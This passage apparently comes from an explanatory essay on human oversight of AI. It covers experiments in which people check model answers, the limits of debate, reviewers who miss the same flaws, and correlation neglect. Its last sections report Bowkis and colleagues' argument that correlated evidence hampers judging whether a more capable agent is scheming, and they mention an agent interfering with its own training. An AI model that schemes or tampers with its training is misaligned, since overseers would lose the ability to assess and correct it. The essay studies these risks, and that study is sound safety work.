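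In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if people would probably find none for a wrong answer either. Suppose that people find no contradiction for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If they start at 75% confidence, finding none should raise it only to 78%. To judge how much their confidence should rise, they would have to compare the two rates, as they would to judge ΔP.

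The guiding questions didn't help much with this. Experts reviewed those written for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many would also have taken a long time to research. An AI system that can't identify its own mistake may not be able to divide the checking into useful parts.

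These results conflict with an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, conversations that led to right answers were shorter (4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6), and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. Doing so improves accuracy as long as people know things the model doesn't, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

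Other experiments have found that debate helps human judges. In many of these, the comparison group heard from a single AI adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who always trusted the adviser would have been right only half the time. Real models are right more often than that, so simply trusting them is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that was free to argue for the answer it favoured.

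Their own tests are only weak evidence against debate, because neither test let two systems answer each other over several turns. The models date from 2023. Current ones could write better arguments and guiding questions, but they could also defend a wrong answer better.

### Three reviewers who miss the same flaw

Even if people answer every small question well, somebody still has to combine the answers. Suppose three reviewers check a piece of work and each misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, all three miss a flaw 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

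Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 10% of flaws, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but all three miss 10.1% of flaws, more than 12 times the figure for independent reviewers. Someone who knew only that each reviewer catches 80% of flaws couldn't tell these situations apart.

Comparing the reviewers in pairs may not reveal the problem either. Consider four equally common flaws:

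| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw 1 | misses | misses | misses |
| Flaw 2 | misses | finds | finds |
| Flaw 3 | finds | misses | finds |
| Flaw 4 | finds | finds | misses |

Each of the three reviewers misses half the flaws. B misses half of the flaws that A misses and half of those that A finds, so ΔP for their misses is 0, as it is for every other pair. An overseer who made a contingency table for every pair would therefore find no relationship. But all three reviewers miss a flaw one time in four, whereas three independent reviewers with the same individual rates would all miss it one time in eight.

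### People who count the same evidence twice

People often treat related pieces of evidence as if they were independent, a tendency economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by having people estimate an unknown number from several reports. The reports came from four computers, each of which had drawn a noisy estimate of the number. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three reports that each averaged it with another computer's estimate.

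One round came from a version of the experiment with 96 participants:

| | First report | Second report | Third report | Fourth report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 810 | −822 | −99 | 409 | 74.5 |
| Mixed reports | 810 | −6 | 355.5 | 609.5 | 442.25 |

People who saw the mixed reports could recover the separate estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 810. For example, the second estimate was 2 × (−6) − 810 = −822. The best answer was therefore 74.5 for both groups. Someone who averaged the mixed reports would give the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 75 among people who saw separate estimates and 208.5 among people who saw mixed reports.

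Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 means using the reports correctly and 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 for mixed reports and 0.05 for separate ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy hardly changed the median for mixed reports (0.65), and people didn't improve over the ten rounds. Participants differed widely, though. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to the correct method and the rest ignored most of the overlap.

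But most participants could do the arithmetic. In a simpler version of the task, the median score for mixed reports was 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann also found that directing people's attention to the overlap and to the separate estimates behind it changed their answers substantially. An overseer's screen could do something similar by showing the original source of each piece of evidence and marking reports that share one.

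The format of the evidence matters too. In three experiments on investment decisions, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that people ignored the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the possible joint outcomes and their probabilities, but took it into account when they drew sample outcomes and saw how both assets had done each time. This result may not apply to every kind of relationship, because people usually judge a contingency better from a table than from single cases. An overseer could still try sampling, by looking at a random sample of known flaws and seeing which reviewers missed each one.

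*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which people who don't work through what would follow from each hypothetical case also ignore correlations that their information doesn't directly show. For example, a person who hears from three reviewers may not ask what the second would have reported if the first had been wrong.

Some people seem to know that they judge correlation poorly. *Correlation Concern* (2021) cites an experiment in which Epstein and Halevy offered people bets that depended on how two events were related. Most participants' choices didn't fit any definite belief about the correlation, and most of those participants liked bets that didn't depend on it at least as much as bets that did. An overseer with the same caution might prefer one decisive test to ten related ones.

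### Ten reassuring papers with one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that correlated evidence is a central obstacle to using AI systems for safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents help study whether the next, more capable agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Researchers would have to combine many results into one probability that the agent is scheming before deciding whether to deploy it.

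In their example, the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But the papers may all depend on the same theory of how such agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent results then favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and someone who started at even odds would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The ten papers then favour safety by only about 5 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 17%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory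 would not take the evidence beyond 5 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such overlap. AI agents may share training data, training methods and network weights. Human reviewers share biases. Papers share assumptions and techniques, some of which are harder to notice than others. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

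They argue that existing methods for dividing up judgements don't solve this. Debate typically treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so the claim holds if every step does. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities, and the right way to do that depends on how the errors in the parts are related. The formula for combining the four counts into ΔP is known in advance, but nobody has a comparable formula for ten papers that share unknown assumptions.

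Some of the smaller questions will also remain hard. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it isn't known how often this is true of safety research.

One response is to rely on less evidence, because a few pieces have fewer possible connections than hundreds do. An AI agent could select the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its selection. Safety engineers in other fields sometimes draw a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which, and use it to calculate the combined probability. The network shows known overlaps, but not assumptions that nobody has noticed.

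Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on sets of related events with known outcomes, to see whether they combine probabilities correctly. They also suggest testing new oversight methods on problems that experts can answer but non-experts can't. If a new method brings non-experts closer to the experts' answers on problems with many overlapping pieces of evidence, it probably handles the overlap better.

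They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new experiments, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would see only the new results and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. People could check a few experiments more thoroughly than hundreds of papers. But if the original papers all relied on the same mistaken theory, the first agent could score well with experiments that reproduced their conclusions without testing the theory.
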